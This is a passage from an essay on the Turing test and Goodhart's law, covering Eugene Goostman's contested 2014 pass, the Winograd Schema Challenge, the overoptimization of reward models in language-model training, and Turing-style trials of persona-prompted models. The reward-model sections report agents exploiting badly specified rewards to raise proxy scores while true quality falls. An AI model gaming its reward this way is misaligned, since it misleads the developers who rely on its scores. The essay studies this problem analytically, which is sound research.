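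The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended the Turing test but dismissed the contest. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) argues that the test sets a goal for engineers, and that the number of judges a program fools is irrelevant to it. Harnad reasoned that if you had exchanged letters with someone all your life, you would conclude that they had a mind without needing to meet them, and that it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine that wrote equally well. The machine would have to be indistinguishable from a person to any judge, for a lifetime. He regarded percentages as "numerology" and compared partly successful programs to a plane that can only taxi. He also thought that letters alone were too narrow, since a program could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed. In his view, a complete test would require a robot that could do everything a person can.

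A program can't meet Harnad's standard with tricks that work only for seven minutes or only on inattentive judges. But no organiser could finish testing for it, because a machine that has lasted ten years might still fail in the eleventh. The standard defines success, but a judge who has only an afternoon must still decide how much that afternoon's conversation shows.

### A machine built to track rats

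Loebner claimed less for the test than many of its defenders did. In a 2003 letter to Salon (Loebner 2003, *Letters*), he called it one measure of intelligence among others. He thought that any program that passed would probably do well on the others too, and that it would be interesting to find out.

In *The flawed Turing test* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was willing to bet that the first machine to pass would lack whatever quality the test is supposed to detect. He based this on Campbell's law. An inspector might question some fourteen-year-olds about the French Revolution and prime numbers, hear them play Mozart, and conclude that they had an excellent all-round education. She would change her mind if she learned that their school knew what she always asked and had taught them nothing else for three years.

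Suppose that nobody had heard of the Turing test and that engineers built a machine to track rats across a city. If the machine then passed the test, Armstrong thought, this would be strong evidence of real intelligence, because nothing in its design was meant to produce convincing conversation. But nearly everyone in the field has heard of the test, so he expected the first machines to pass to be built for the purpose, and a pass by such a machine is much weaker evidence.

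Suppose that 1% of rat-trackers and 1% of machines built for the test are intelligent, and that an intelligent machine of either kind passes half the time. If an unintelligent rat-tracker would pass only once in 100,000 attempts, a pass makes it about 99.8% likely that the machine is intelligent. If an unintelligent machine built for the test would pass once in ten attempts, a pass raises the probability from 1% to only about 5%. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, and the probabilities would still differ because of what the judges know about how each machine was made.

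Armstrong accepted that this was a matter of degree, and that passing a longer and more intricate test would be more convincing. But he thought machines could achieve a lot with narrow skills, as IBM's Watson had when it beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* without showing much ability at anything else. He proposed devising many variations on the Turing test and keeping them secret, just as researchers who train a program hold back some of their data to test it on. He wanted examiners to change the conditions, add requirements and even be unfair, in ways that a general intelligence could handle and a specialised program could not. They might, for example, ask a chatbot to do calculus. Designers of AI benchmarks have since tried keeping test items secret.

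Several commenters objected that Turing's test already works this way. One argued that, unlike a school exam, it has no syllabus to teach to, because an interrogator can ask anything, and no pass mark, because a human witness faces the same questions. *Jeopardy!* is a poor comparison because its questions don't change in response to a contestant's answers.

The same commenter showed how quickly follow-up questions defeat stored answers. A judge could ask a witness whether a big toe is heavier than a jumbo jet, and then whether a symphony is heavier than a sonnet. A programmer might have prepared for both, but the judge could then ask which question is better for catching a computer. The answer depends on the pair, so a programmer with stored answers to 10,000 questions would need 100 million to cover every ordered pair. Another commenter replied that once someone publishes a decisive question,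 programmers can prepare for that one too.

The Loebner transcripts support both sides. Free questioning lets judges ask something new, and the programs did worse in 1995, when judges were free to do this and knew how. But judges don't always do it. Hutchens could prepare for an open-ended conversation because the questions people asked were predictable, down to the sums and nonsense words they used as traps, and he could read them in the transcripts. Without any change to the test, skilled judges who vary their questions and have time to follow up can therefore supply much of the variety and secrecy that Armstrong wanted.

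A typed conversation leaves out much of what intelligent beings do. Armstrong suggested abandoning the agreed format, perhaps by asking the witness to make a video on a given theme or bet real money. Commenters worried that many people would fail such tasks, and one imagined a mute stranger from the street who had to download speech software and use it without arousing suspicion. An examiner who adds such tasks also needs to give them to a human witness, as in Turing's three-party test, to tell whether failing them reveals a machine.

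## Eugene Goostman and the test proposed in its place, 2011 to 2022

At a contest held at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and could ask about anything. The University of Reading, which organised the event, declared in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test and that no computer had done so before.

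### The trials of 2012 and 2014

Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues began developing Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who had a guinea pig and whose father was a gynaecologist. Goostman had come second in the Loebner Prize several times by 2012, according to The Aperiodical. By the organisers' count, it misled 25% of the judges in a trial at Reading in 2008 and 29% in another at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth.

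The Bletchley Park trial was also meant to settle whether the test is harder for a machine when the judge questions it alone (a two-party test) or alongside a person (a three-party test). Shah, Warwick and colleagues, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* (2014), pooled the results of five programs, each questioned for five minutes at a time. Judges failed to identify the machine in seven of 30 two-party tests (23%) and in eight of 60 three-party tests (13%). They concluded that the three-party test is harder for machines. That may well be true, but chance could easily produce a gap this large. In two of the seven two-party failures, the judge had only said "unsure", and without those two the figures are 17% and 13%.

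In 2014 the organisers used only the three-party test. They recruited 30 judges and 30 hidden people, and invited the makers of five programs. Every judge tested every program once, each time alongside a different hidden person, for a total of 150 five-minute games. After each game the judge marked both the program and the person as human, machine or unsure.

Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) published all ten transcripts with the judges' verdicts and counted "unsure" as a success for the program.

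| Verdict on Goostman | Verdict on the person | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 2 |
| Human | Human | 4 |
| Unsure | Human | 2 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 |

Only six judges, or 20%, took Goostman for a person, not the 33% the university had announced. Four of those six also marked the real person as human, although the organisers had told every judge that one witness was a machine.

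Later researchers have usually made the interrogator in a three-party game choose which witness is human. They report a *win rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine. The published verdicts allow a rough estimate of Goostman's win rate. Three judges rated it above the person, 20 rated the person higher, and seven gave both witnesses the same mark, including two who called both machines. If those seven had been made to choose, Goostman would have won between three and ten of the 30 games, a win rate of 10% to 33%. A program that judges couldn't tell from a person would win about half.

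Counting "unsure" as a success also rewards a program for giving the judge no evidence. Cleverbot, which came last, misled two of 30 judges by this count, but *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) reports that nobody marked it as human. In one game it didn't reply at all, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge sent six messages, including "silence is golden", and then marked it as unsure, which counted as a success.

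Thirty games are also too few to support a claim about a threshold of 30%. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%. A program that misleads a quarter of judges in the long run would mislead ten or more out of 30 about one time in five. Goostman was also the best of five programs, which together misled judges in 20% of their games. If all five had been equally good, the chance of at least one reaching ten would have been a little over one in four. Goostman's earlier results suggest that it was better than most of its rivals, but the rise from 29% in 2012 to 33% in 2014 amounts to about one judge in 30.

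### A boy who could be forgiven

Veselov said in the university's announcement that Goostman could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. His nationality made his flawed English plausible too. The organisers had told the judges to expect children and non-native speakers among the hidden people, so a judge had good reason to excuse gaps in knowledge and mistakes in English.

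One judge told Goostman, "I live in a prison of abstractions." It replied "Tell me more about Prison" and added that it liked to learn about different places. The program had apparently inserted one of the judge's words into a stock phrase, much as ELIZA would. The reply would look like a malfunction if it came from an educated adult, but a boy with limited English might well take Prison for the name of a town. The judge marked Goostman as a teenage boy who was not a native speaker and the real person as a machine.

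The character could also refuse to answer. When one judge asked whether its guinea pig, Bill, was male or female, Goostman suggested asking Bill. Another judge, an expert on robotics, asked how heavy it was. Goostman said that its grandfather had taught it not to give out information about itself, and asked where the judge was from. This judge marked it as human.

Even Goostman's mistakes were prewritten. In four of the ten transcripts it asks "Where do you came from, by the way?" Word-for-word repetition had given away many Loebner programs, but each judge at the Royal Society talked to Goostman only once, for five minutes shared with another witness. The ten judges each sent it between four and nine messages.

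Four of the six judges who took Goostman for a person marked it as a non-native speaker, which suggests that the character helped. It can't be the whole explanation, because one judge took it for an adult native speaker, and Warwick and Shah point out that it said little about who it was in most of the ten games. They give as much weight to its habit of asking questions, which let it choose the subject. After the 2012 trial, the computer scientist John Barnden, who was the independent adjudicator in 2014, explained that testing the character's effect would require running two versions of the program, one with the personality suppressed. Neither the 2012 nor the 2014 trial did this, though researchers later made a similar comparison using language models and persona prompts.

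The people chatting in the other window also helped Goostman. Warwick and Shah found their conversations shorter and often duller than Goostman's. One judge asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she answered that she had as many as right hands. The judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah had noticed in earlier trials that judges tend to associate humour with machines.

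Simple questions exposed Goostman quickly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil asked it how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. Goostman answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number, according to Popular Science. In a conversation reprinted in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has and later how many an ant has. Goostman guessed between two and four both times.

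Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, object that conversations like these are not Turing tests, because the questioner already knows that the witness is a program. They are right that these conversations shouldn't count as failed tests. But the judges could have asked the same questions, and those whom Goostman misled made little use of them. Two of the ten did set a small reasoning problem, one about left hands and the other about why drownings rise with ice-cream sales, but both put it to the person rather than to Goostman.

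### Where the 30% came from

The threshold came from Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, which Warwick and Shah treat as the pass mark. They argue that Turing gave numbers for the game nowhere else and never mentioned any length of time except five minutes. They also cite his 1952 remark that a machine would pass if it fooled "a considerable portion of a jury" of people who were not experts on machines.

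Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, thought it "a great shame" that the press had reported a pass. The college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* sets out the objections. The 30% figure was Turing's forecast, not his criterion, and five minutes was too short to establish human-level AI. By making the chatbot a 13-year-old Ukrainian, the designers had "bent the rules from the beginning". PARRY had also reached the same threshold in 1972, though the psychiatrists it misled had only read transcripts.

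Shieber, the former Loebner referee, read Turing the same way. He argued that a machine passes when judges do no better than chance, and these judges had identified Goostman about two times in three. He added that Turing's forecast describes a much easier test than the one Turing proposed, so easy that ELIZA had arguably met it in the 1960s. He found nothing in Goostman's methods that was new since then.

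Shanahan and Shieber have the better reading of the 1950 paper, because its sentence about 70% begins "I believe that in about fifty years' time". The 1952 remark is better evidence for Warwick and Shah, since a considerable portion of a jury could be less than half. But it doesn't give a number, and the 2014 result depends heavily on how the judges' answers are counted. If a judge has to mark the machine as human, Goostman scored 20%. If "unsure" counts as well, it scored 33%. If a judge has to identify both witnesses correctly, another three judges failed, for a score of 43%. Warwick and Shah chose the middle figure and described it as the strict one. They also give the pass mark as "more than 30%" in one paper and 30% or more in the other, so a program that misled nine judges would have failed under the first rule and passed under the second.

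The two sides also disagreed about what the test measures. Shanahan rejected the pass because human-level AI was still a long way off. Warwick and Shah replied that Turing's test had never been a test of human-like intelligence, and that a pass shows only some ability to communicate. In the same paper, they point out that a program could pass by staying silent, even if the computer was switched off. Their argument defends the announcement but removes most of the reason to care about it. Warwick and Shah also accept that a jury of twelve experts would probably not have been fooled.

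Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the 30 judges, recalled in Communications of the ACM that there was no big party at the Royal Society when Warwick read out the result. Mols thought most people could see that this was nothing like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Goostman is a clearer case of Goodhart's law than the Loebner Prize. Turing's 30% might have been a fair sign of progress if nobody had tried to reach it. Goostman's developers spent more than a decade on a character and a way of steering conversations, and their program reached 30% even though it could not add two and two when asked about marbles.

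### A question with no room for charm

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a replacement for Turing's test in 2011, three years before Goostman's success. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) set it out in full in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They agreed with Turing that behaviour is the right thing to test, but objected that his test depends on deception, since even an intelligent machine would have to lie when asked how tall it was or what its parents were like.

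Levesque and colleagues also thought that conversation makes evasion too easy. In the Loebner transcripts they found wordplay, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts: "Everything, it would seem, except clear and direct answers to questions." A judge can respond to evasion only by asking more questions, which takes time, and two judges can read the same transcript and disagree. They wanted a test that English-speaking adults would find easy, that needed no expert to mark it, and that covered a broad range of subjects. The last condition ruled out the distorted digits that websites use to keep programs out, since a program might learn to read those without being able to do anything else.

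They settled on pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. The two sentences differ by only a word or two. Both contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the change of wording reverses the answer. One of theirs reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big. A reader might work it out like this:

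1. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could be the trophy or the suitcase.
2. The sentence is about putting one object inside another. This fails if the inner object is too big or the outer one is too small.
3. The trophy is the inner object, so the trophy is too big.
4. In the twin sentence "small" replaces "big". The word order and all the other words are the same, but now the answer is the suitcase.

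People do this without noticing that the sentence is ambiguous. A program that always picks the first object mentioned will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. The examiner randomly chooses one sentence from each pair, so the program scores about 50% over a whole test. Levesque and colleagues proposed 50 questions, which would give someone who guessed about two chances in a billion of getting 45 or more right. A reply such as "Ask Bill personally" would be wrong.

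A badly written schema can still reveal the answer. In one of their examples, women stop taking some pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could answer by checking which words tend to occur together, without considering the rest of the sentence. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was going so fast. The word "fast" is associated with racecars, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

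A good schema was supposed to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reveal the answer. Levesque and colleagues added the condition that nobody had posted the answers online. They planned to keep the contest questions hidden, but they also published more than 100 example schemas on a web page, and researchers later used them as a benchmark.

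They expected that a successful program would need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, which its designers would write down in a formal language. If statistics worked better, they wrote, "so be it", but elsewhere in the paper they said that a system using statistics alone would not conform to the spirit of the test. Programmers were therefore free to try statistics, but the paper didn't settle what success by that method would mean.

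### From 58% to 90%

Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 to the first system to win. Four systems entered the contest in 2016. It opened with a round of pronoun questions that were simpler than Winograd schemas and had no twin sentence. Scientific American reports that the best system got 58% of the 60 questions right, when the organisers required 90%. Only systems that did well in this round would go on to the real schemas, and no system did well enough.

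Language models then raised the scores quickly. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and checked which version a language model rated more probable. For the trophy question, this meant comparing "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big". A combination of 14 models got 64% on 273 questions from the public collection. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in 2019. By the end of that year, researchers had passed 90% by training a model further on pronoun questions.

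Some of the published schemas contained the kind of clue they were written to avoid. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, judged that 37 of the 273 questions could be answered from word associations. Trinh and Le's system got 84% of those right and 61% of the rest. Removing the 37 lowers its overall score by only three percentage points, to 61%, though that isn't far above guessing. Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two names in sentences where this should change the answer from one name to the other. If Joan thanks Susan for her help, for example, Susan did the helping, and swapping the names makes Joan the helper. The system often failed to change its answer.

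Leaked answers were another possible explanation. The larger GPT-3 scored about 89% in OpenAI's 2020 tests without special training on such questions. OpenAI searched the model's training data and found 132 of the schemas there. Accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower on the questions this check hadn't flagged. The contamination that Levesque and colleagues feared had happened, but it seems to account for little of GPT-3's score.

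Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the statistical clues in *WinoGrande*, a collection of about 44,000 questions modelled on Winograd's. They paid online workers to write twin sentences, and other workers checked that people could answer them. A language model then turned each question into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained many simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers alone. They left out the questions that the classifiers kept getting right, because these probably contained clues. This filtering can catch patterns that no human editor would notice.

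People scored 94% on the filtered test. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 79% after training on the rest of the collection. After the same training, it scored 90% on the original 273 questions.

The fall from 90% to 79% suggests that RoBERTa had relied partly on clues in the older questions, but the filter's own use of RoBERTa to turn questions into numbers weakens that evidence. The filter removed questions whose answers were easy to predict from those numbers, and may have removed some that RoBERTa could answer without relying on clues. The human score shows that people could still answer the remaining questions, but not how much each effect contributed to the fall. Models soon improved despite the filter, and by 2021 a team at the institute that had produced WinoGrande reported a score of about 87%.

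### What the defeat established

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the 2012 paper's three authors, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan and others in 2022. They accepted that machines had beaten the test but argued that the machines still lacked common sense.

The defeat did refute the forecast about method. Nobody had to write down the facts about trophies and suitcases in a formal language, because a model trained to predict text could learn enough to answer. "Google-proof" had meant that the questions could not be answered by counting which words occur together. A large language model learns far more complicated patterns, possibly including some that amount to knowing what fits inside what.

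It is harder to say whether those patterns deserve to be called understanding. Levesque and colleagues originally claimed that anything that answers such questions correctly is very probably behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person. After seeing which systems passed, two of them no longer considered a high score enough. They may have been right about the systems of 2019, which made elementary mistakes on other tasks. But people who expect a test to require common sense, then decide after a machine passes that it didn't, need evidence from outside the test. Otherwise no score could ever count in a machine's favour. The swapped names and filtered questions provide such evidence, but they concern models that developers replaced years ago and don't show what current ones can do.

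Goostman would have scored about 50% on Winograd schemas, and its charm would not have raised that score, so the design worked in that respect. But the fixed format that made its conversational tricks useless also made it easy to train models for the test. Researchers could commission tens of thousands of similar questions with known answers and train a model on them until it scored 90%.

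## How optimisation separates a score from its target, 2018 to 2026

Goostman's developers raised its score by giving it a character and a habit of changing the subject. RoBERTa's score on Winograd schemas probably came partly from statistical clues in the questions. In both cases the proxy rose more than the target, but for different reasons. Some causes of this gap only inflate the score, while others can make the target worse. In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant sorted these causes into four variants of Goodhart's law.

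### Four variants

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for its error. If the inspector gives a prize to the school with the highest score, the winner is probably a good school that also had a lucky day, so its score overstates how good it is. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this variant "cannot be avoided".

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases unlike those where people first saw the proxy work. Among ordinary school essays, longer ones tend to be better, so marking by length works fairly well, but it fails when a pupil hands in forty pages.

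*Causal* Goodhart happens when the person who relies on a measure changes something that affects the score but not the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who teaches pupils test-taking skills. Their arithmetic marks go up, but they know no more arithmetic than before.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with different goals. The contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on test scores, taught pupils the answers. Altering marks would be causal Goodhart if the inspector did it herself, but adversarial if a teacher she was judging did it.

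Real cases often mix the variants, and researchers can't tell from a misleading score which of them produced it. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when they discuss language models. Applying a label requires evidence of how the score diverged from the target.

### The best of a thousand

The regressional variant is simple to calculate. Suppose each candidate has a true quality G and the test adds an error E, so the score is M = G + E. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero.

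If quality and error have the same spread, they are interchangeable, and someone who sees only the total has no reason to credit more of it to one than to the other. The best estimate of quality is therefore half the score. If the error's spread is twice as large, its variance (the square of the spread) is four times as large. A normal error of that size behaves exactly like the sum of four independent errors, each with the same spread as quality. The score then has five interchangeable parts, of which quality is one, so expected quality is a fifth of the score. The same reasoning leads to the general formula:

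expected G, given M = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E))

Now suppose 1,000 candidates take the test and the highest score wins. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The results below assume that quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
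| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The noisiest test produces the highest winning score but picks the winner with the lowest quality. Even that winner is much better than a candidate picked at random, whose expected quality is zero. Selecting from more candidates also continues to help. With an error of 1, increasing the pool to a million candidates raises the winner's average quality from 2.3 to about 3.4.

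Regressional Goodhart alone therefore makes a score misleading, but not harmful to choose by. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, suggests that this is the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can use the formula to discount the score. The discount corrects the estimate of the winner's quality, but it can't be used to identify better candidates who had less luck.

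### When errors are occasionally enormous

Normally distributed errors do limited damage because very large ones are rare. An error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. Other errors have a *heavy tail*, which means extreme values are much more common. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same number, however large the error is.

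Suppose a marking machine is perfectly accurate except that it adds 50 points to one paper in every thousand, at random. If quality again has a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring paper has an average quality of about 1.5 when there are ten papers and about 2.3 when there are 100, but only about 1.4 when there are 1,000. Among 1,000 papers, there is a 63% chance that at least one receives the extra points. The winner is then one of those papers, and its quality is probably ordinary.

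This machine always adds the same 50 points, so with many more candidates the best of the favoured papers would win and quality would start to recover. If the errors have a heavy tail, a still larger error is always possible, so the winner can continue to be the candidate with the largest error.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews recent proofs of how much the effect depends on the tails. Several come from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which calls the effect *weak* when optimising the proxy further is useless for the target and *strong* when it is harmful. The table gives four of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, all of which assume that error is independent of quality.

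| Quality | Error | Average quality as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, with a thinner tail than a power law | Rises, then levels off (weak) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back towards the average of all candidates (strong) |
| Power law, with a heavier tail than the error | Power law | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide |

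A high correlation between score and quality gives little protection against the strong effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that, when errors follow a power law, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even if the correlation is 0.99.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. The proxy estimated the user's satisfaction but understated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, it correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the proxy reached a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they present it as suggestive, not as proof that this happens in practice.

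Errors are often related to quality, which can make matters worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, so stricter selection lowers quality without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found a case where large errors go with low quality and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. But they also proved that when quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selecting on the score keeps raising quality even if the two are related. Each result depends on its assumptions, and only measurement can show which assumptions fit a real test.

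### Optimising against a reward model

Researchers can take such measurements using language models. Developers often train these models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. Those scores are a proxy for what people want.

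Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this goes too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a model in place of people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
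2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of these comparisons for checking.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score the resulting answers.

The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

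They measured how far each method had gone using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from those of the original model. Their distance d is the square root of this divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000 and 3.2 when n is 60,000.

As d increased, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the original model's average:

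- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks when d is α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. If the curves hold that far, a model optimised beyond the return to zero is worse than the one the researchers started with.

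Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

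Luck alone can't explain the fall, because under the selection formula expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved. They thought it was mainly extremal Goodhart, with optimisation pushing the language model towards answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. For instance, a reward model might have learned that longer answers are better and kept rewarding length after extra length stopped improving the answers.

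The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, but later evidence makes heavy-tailed errors a less likely alternative. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection on the score ends up giving no better quality than no selection. They also examined two openly available reward models. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly normal. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but it doesn't show that they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues thought they probably were not.

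### What later experiments confirmed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The models wrote summaries, which GPT-4 compared with summaries written by people. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When this movement was only loosely limited, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve and a parabola both fitted the results well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

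Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation in these experiments. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model made little difference, but they had tried only two sizes and used separate reward models. In the direct methods, one model serves as both language model and reward model, so a larger one may also have learned people's preferences more accurately. However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, reaching higher proxy scores but lower true scores.

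Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the initial rise to picking the best of n candidates. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly with the square root of log n, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n. True quality should therefore rise in proportion to d as long as the reward model can still rank better answers above good ones. In their theory, the useful amount of divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so developers would have to square that number to double the useful divergence.

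Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach closely followed the predicted curve. They have not yet tested the theory with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

All of these experiments used a model as the judge, which is itself a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using a gold model that had learned from Reddit votes. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model began with the same line. A human reader would soon notice the repetition, but the gold model rated each story against only one other, so its ratings didn't take into account that the same opening appeared in hundreds of stories.

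Raychev and colleagues also found that testing the judges poorly predicted how useful they would be in training. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. When a different model compared some of the stories, it preferred those by writers trained with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show whether they were better.

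### When aiming at the proxy still helps

In the experiments where true quality fell, it had usually risen first, so some optimisation was better than none. Quality may also not fall at all within the range of optimisation that developers use. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on how far a writer could move from its starting point, its peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100, and the loosest setting they tried gave the best result.

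The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proof that, for a broad class of methods like best-of-n, true quality inevitably rises and then falls. This can't be true of every proxy, because true quality never falls when the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed.

Developers can also postpone the decline by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would then add only as much as going from one to two, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

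The selection formula also assumes a fixed pool of candidates, but teaching and training can change the candidates. Aiming at the score can then raise real ability, unless there is an easier way to do well, as there is in Turing's game. The easier way can even harm real ability by taking time or effort away from developing it.

Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves many parts of them unconstrained. They want to limit optimisation because nobody can work out in advance where the harm will begin. Their claim about the default is weakly supported, since the proofs they rely on cover only particular distributions and they did not measure the errors of any real system.

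They have a stronger case that the turning point is hard to predict. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the fall was visible only in the gold score. Developers who have a separate measure of the target can track it and stop optimising when it starts to fall. But if they also use that measure to pick the best of many versions, the winner's score will be a little too high.

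## Language models judged human, 2023 to 2026

Eugene Goostman's developers spent more than a decade on their character, a boy from Odessa. With a language model, a researcher can create a new character in an afternoon by writing a *persona prompt*, which tells the model what kind of person to play and how that person writes. The model composes its own replies, so nobody has to predict what interrogators will ask. Researchers have run many Turing-style trials of language models since 2023, with very different results. In one trial, the model fooled only one of 37 interrogators, while in another, interrogators judged the model, rather than the real person, to be the human in almost three-quarters of games.

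### One witness at a time

The largest trial was an online game called Human or Not. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either another player or one of several language models with persona prompts, and then guessed which it was. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players guessed correctly in 68% of all games but took the bot for a person in 40% of games against bots.

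Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, gave interrogators five minutes with a single witness. In an October 2023 trial, they compared eight versions of GPT-4 and four of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, using different prompts and settings. Interrogators judged the best GPT-4 version human in 49.7% of games and judged real people human in 66%. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) note in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, did better than all four GPT-3.5 versions and three of the GPT-4 versions. Whether GPT-4 seemed more human than ELIZA could therefore depend on its prompt and settings.

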